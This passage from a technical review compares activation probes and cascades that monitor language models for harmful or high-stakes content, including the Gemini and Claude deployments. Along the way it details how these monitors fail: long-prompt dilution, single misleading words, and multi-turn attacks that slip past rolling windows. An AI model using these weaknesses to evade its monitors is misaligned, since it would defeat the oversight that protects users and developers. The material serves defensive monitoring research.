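The attention probe did best on the development data, with an average AUROC above 0.95, and scored 0.916 on the test sets. Softmax weighting did slightly better than attention on the test sets, and the mean came close. Using only the last token worked poorly throughout. McKenzie and colleagues think the three best rules did well because judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. Every text was also under about 4,000 tokens, so these results reveal little about dilution.

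A classifier based on word frequencies did much worse than the attention probe, but single words could still mislead the probe. It classified a message about collecting a food order through the emergency exit as high-stakes, and removing the word "emergency" changed the classification to low-stakes. In a message about a signal jammer, the score was high at "jammer", but most of the attention weight was on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

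McKenzie and colleagues also tested language models as monitors. The best was Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to classify the conversation. They report its average AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, both above the probe's 0.916. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes texts and the best language model 55%. They consider both too weak to act on alone if false alarms directly affect users, and suggest running the probe at a false-positive rate of 20–40% and sending the texts it flags to a stronger monitor.

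By the paper's estimate, the probe's attention pooling takes 16,384 arithmetic operations per token. An 8-billion-parameter monitor takes about 16 billion, or roughly 1 million times as many, and the 70-billion-parameter monitor takes 140 billion, or roughly 8.5 million times as many. The comparison assumes that the model under observation is already computing the hidden states for its reply.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute scores every text and one that needs more scores only some of them. They sent the texts with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. Using a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 40% of the texts in this way worked as well as using it on all of them. The median works as a boundary here because half of the test texts were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, where most conversations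 are harmless, a text with a median score would probably be clearly harmless, and they do not recommend this rule for deployment.

Training on just 32 labelled texts from the same source as the test texts also improved the probes. With more of these texts, the probes outperformed the prompted 70B model.

### Learning which tokens and layers matter

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, gave the attention probe several heads, each with its own q and w. It also added a learned position term, so the weight of token t in a head is proportional to exp(q · h(t) + bt). When b is large and positive, almost all the weight goes to the last token, so the probe imitates a last-token probe. It can also imitate a mean probe, because every token has the same weight when q and b are zero.

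In tests on two small Gemma models, the attention probe did not always match the better of the mean and last-token probes. Mean probes beat last-token probes on one collection of datasets and lost to them on another. The attention probe mostly beat the mean probe with eight heads, but had mixed results with one. On the second collection, even eight heads were not clearly better than the last-token probe. The attention formula includes the last-token rule as a special case, so training probably did not find the right weights. Mean probes also scored higher with a different optimiser, so small differences between pooling rules may come from training.

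In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) pooled over the tokens within each layer and then over the layers, the same order as the axial probe for FIBS. They compared three pooling methods, using the same one for both steps each time, on ToxicChat, the collection of real chatbot messages on which Latent Guard had done badly. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Way of combining | Added weights in Llama | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
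|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean or maximum | about 3,000 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| One learned score per token or layer | 100,000 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 80.9 |
| Multi-head self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 86.2 | 83.8 |

The ranking was the same in all three models. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained on a different safety dataset, the three scores for Llama fell to 53.3, 64.8 and 72.9, but the ranking did not change.

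The second option would probably lose its advantage on long texts. It computes the weights from tanh(w · h(t)), which always lies between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single token can get at most 0.7% of the weight, so the rule differs little from a plain mean.

### Scoring a text as it grows

A monitor that can interrupt a reply must update its score with every token. For a mean, it needs to keep only a running sum and a count. For attention pooling, it can avoid reprocessing earlier tokens by keeping two running sums, one of the weighted scores and one of the weights.

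Another option is an exponential moving average (EMA), which needs only one stored number:

e(t) = α s(t) + (1 − α) e(t − 1)

It starts at e(0) = 0, and the final score is its highest value. With α = 0.5, texts A and B both score 3, because the scores of A's two adjacent tokens accumulate while B's single high score is halved.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested this rule on prompts asking for information about biological weapons. They trained probes on hidden states from a Claude 3 model, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The EMA and mean probes had the same training, so comparing them isolates the effect of the pooling rule used at test time.

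Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared the probes with separate classifiers by the area under the detection curve for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which needed about 0.6% of the main model's computation. The EMA probe ranked between classifiers that needed 2% and 9% of that computation. They attribute the difference between the two probes to dilution in long prompts.

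A suffix probe, which appends a question about biological weapons as in Tillman and Mossing's prompted probing, gave similar results. The suffix requires extra computation in the main model, so the EMA probe was the better first stage when saving compute mattered most. Using the EMA probe as the first stage and a full-sized classifier as the second reduced computation by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance. Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential, so the compute figures for the probes are only illustrative.

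The best rule for judging a finished reply can differ from the best rule for monitoring a reply as it is generated. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, September 2026) compared four probes with two monitors that read only the text. The replies came from Qwen2.5-32B, and the probes read its hidden states at layer 48. The last three columns cover monitoring during generation.

| Monitor | AUROC on whole replies | Harmful replies caught | Safe replies flagged | Median point of first alarm |
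|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% of the reply |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Rolling-mean probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16.3% | 16% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.996 | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3% |

The mean was the best probe for whole replies, but the rolling mean was clearly better during generation. The fine-tuned text monitor was almost perfect on whole replies but poor on unfinished ones. Qwen3Guard, which is built for streaming, caught the most harmful replies and raised alarms earliest, but it flagged more than three times as many safe replies as the rolling-mean probe. An alarm 14% of the way through a reply may still come too late if the harmful content is at the beginning.

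The thresholds for whole replies worked poorly on new data. Guan and colleagues set the mean probe's threshold to flag 5% of safe replies in the calibration set, but the probe flagged 19% of safe replies in the test set.

### Prompts of up to a million tokens in Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes on a much larger change in prompt length between training and testing. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's side of the exchange, at the layer halfway through the model. The training set contained 3,175 examples and no long prompts. To make long test prompts, they combined harmful or harmless requests with large amounts of program code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

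| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| EMA of a linear probe | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest rolling attention mean | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% |

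These results match the errors expected from the formulas. The mean and attention probes missed most attacks, while rules based on a maximum caught nearly all of them but raised more false alarms. MultiMax adds up each head's highest token score, so every head can contribute its own false alarm.

The mean probe's result may be partly due to poor training. On a set of public datasets, the same training code gave a linear probe a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues say they had tuned their settings for larger probes. Poor training does not explain the attention probe's result, because that probe was one of the best on those datasets.

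The probe they selected for further experiments combines attention with a rolling window. A small neural network first transforms each token's hidden state to give a vector y(t). Each head then computes a weighted mean over ten tokens:

r(t) = Σ α(j) v(j) / Σ α(j), with j running from t − 9 to t

Here v(j) is the head's score for token j, and α(j) is its attention weight. The result is the highest value of r(t) in the text. The weights are normalized only within each ten-token window, so each token in a harmful passage is weighted against nine others instead of hundreds of thousands. A few high scores in a row still raise the result more than a single one.

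Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but training then took 22 times the computing resources. A million-token prompt produces a million vectors, and the full set did not fit in the accelerators' memory. The rolling version needed only short texts for training.

Kramár and colleagues averaged the error rates across all their test sets, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The paper says at one point that a variant of the probe outperformed all the language models, but its own table gives that variant an error of 2.50%, higher than both Flash and Pro. Elsewhere the paper uses the word "comparable", which is a fairer description given how wide the uncertainty is.

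The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. A cascade that sent uncertain cases to Flash had lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The version with the lowest error sent about 8% of cases to Flash, though here too the intervals overlapped.

Changes other than length also caused trouble. The selected probe missed 26% of synthetic attacks that developed over several turns and flagged 11% of harmless conversations with a similar structure. A ten-token window cannot combine evidence from distant messages unless attention has already brought it together in the hidden states. Prompted Flash missed 14% of these attacks but flagged 20% of the harmless conversations. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now deployed in Gemini.

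### A probe as the first stage for Claude

Anthropic's system also reads the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that detects help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe joins the hidden states from all layers at each token, so nobody has to choose a layer. In the paper's tests, probes that used fewer layers consistently did worse.

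The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which is awkward for a probe that must give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with the same words as a harmless one. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards uncertainty on those shared words. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this in two steps. They average the scores over 16 tokens to get z(t), then weight the training error at each position:

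loss = Σ w(t) · error(y, z(t)), with w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ)

Here y is the label of the exchange, the error is the usual one for a logistic probe, and τ is 1. Suppose a harmful exchange has a harmless opening that scores −3 and a harmful passage that scores 3. The opening gets 0.2% of the weight and the passage 99.8%, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. If the whole exchange is harmless but has the same scores, the false alarm at 3 gets 99.8% of the weight and a large penalty. Averaging and weighting each improved detection, and combining them worked best.

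During a conversation, the system replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average, which needs less storage. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe and classifier together did better than either alone, partly because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

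Anthropic ran the system on production traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025, without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, including both justified refusals and false alarms. The system needed 3.5% as much extra computation as the previous generation of classifiers, and about a fortieth as much as a single classifier reading every exchange. Determined attackers remain a problem for both companies' systems, although Anthropic's testers found only one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours.

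The evidence on how conversation length affects detection is weaker than for Gemini. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues truncated the texts in their probe comparisons to 20,000 tokens. The month of production traffic shows how often the system would have refused, but not how many harmful exchanges it missed, so we can't tell from it whether detection gets worse in very long conversations.

The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) attribute such false positives to training rules that let a few technical terms dominate the score. They instead average the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and add a penalty when scores within a harmless text vary widely. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this improved the detection rate by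 35.55% over strong earlier streaming probes.

The first change does less than it appears to, because the windows overlap. A single high-scoring token belongs to 16 windows, so the eight highest windows may all contain it. With two-token windows, the average of the two highest scores is 3 for both text A and text B, whereas the single highest score differed between them. More of the improvement may therefore come from the penalty, or from how the new rule changes training.

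He and colleagues also tested their method on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes texts, where it trailed the best of the other probes by up to 1.4%. These texts average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the exchanges about weapons. He and colleagues suggest that short texts give a streaming probe too little sustained evidence, and that "high-stakes" is a vaguer category than help with weapons. The two collections differ in both length and category, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.
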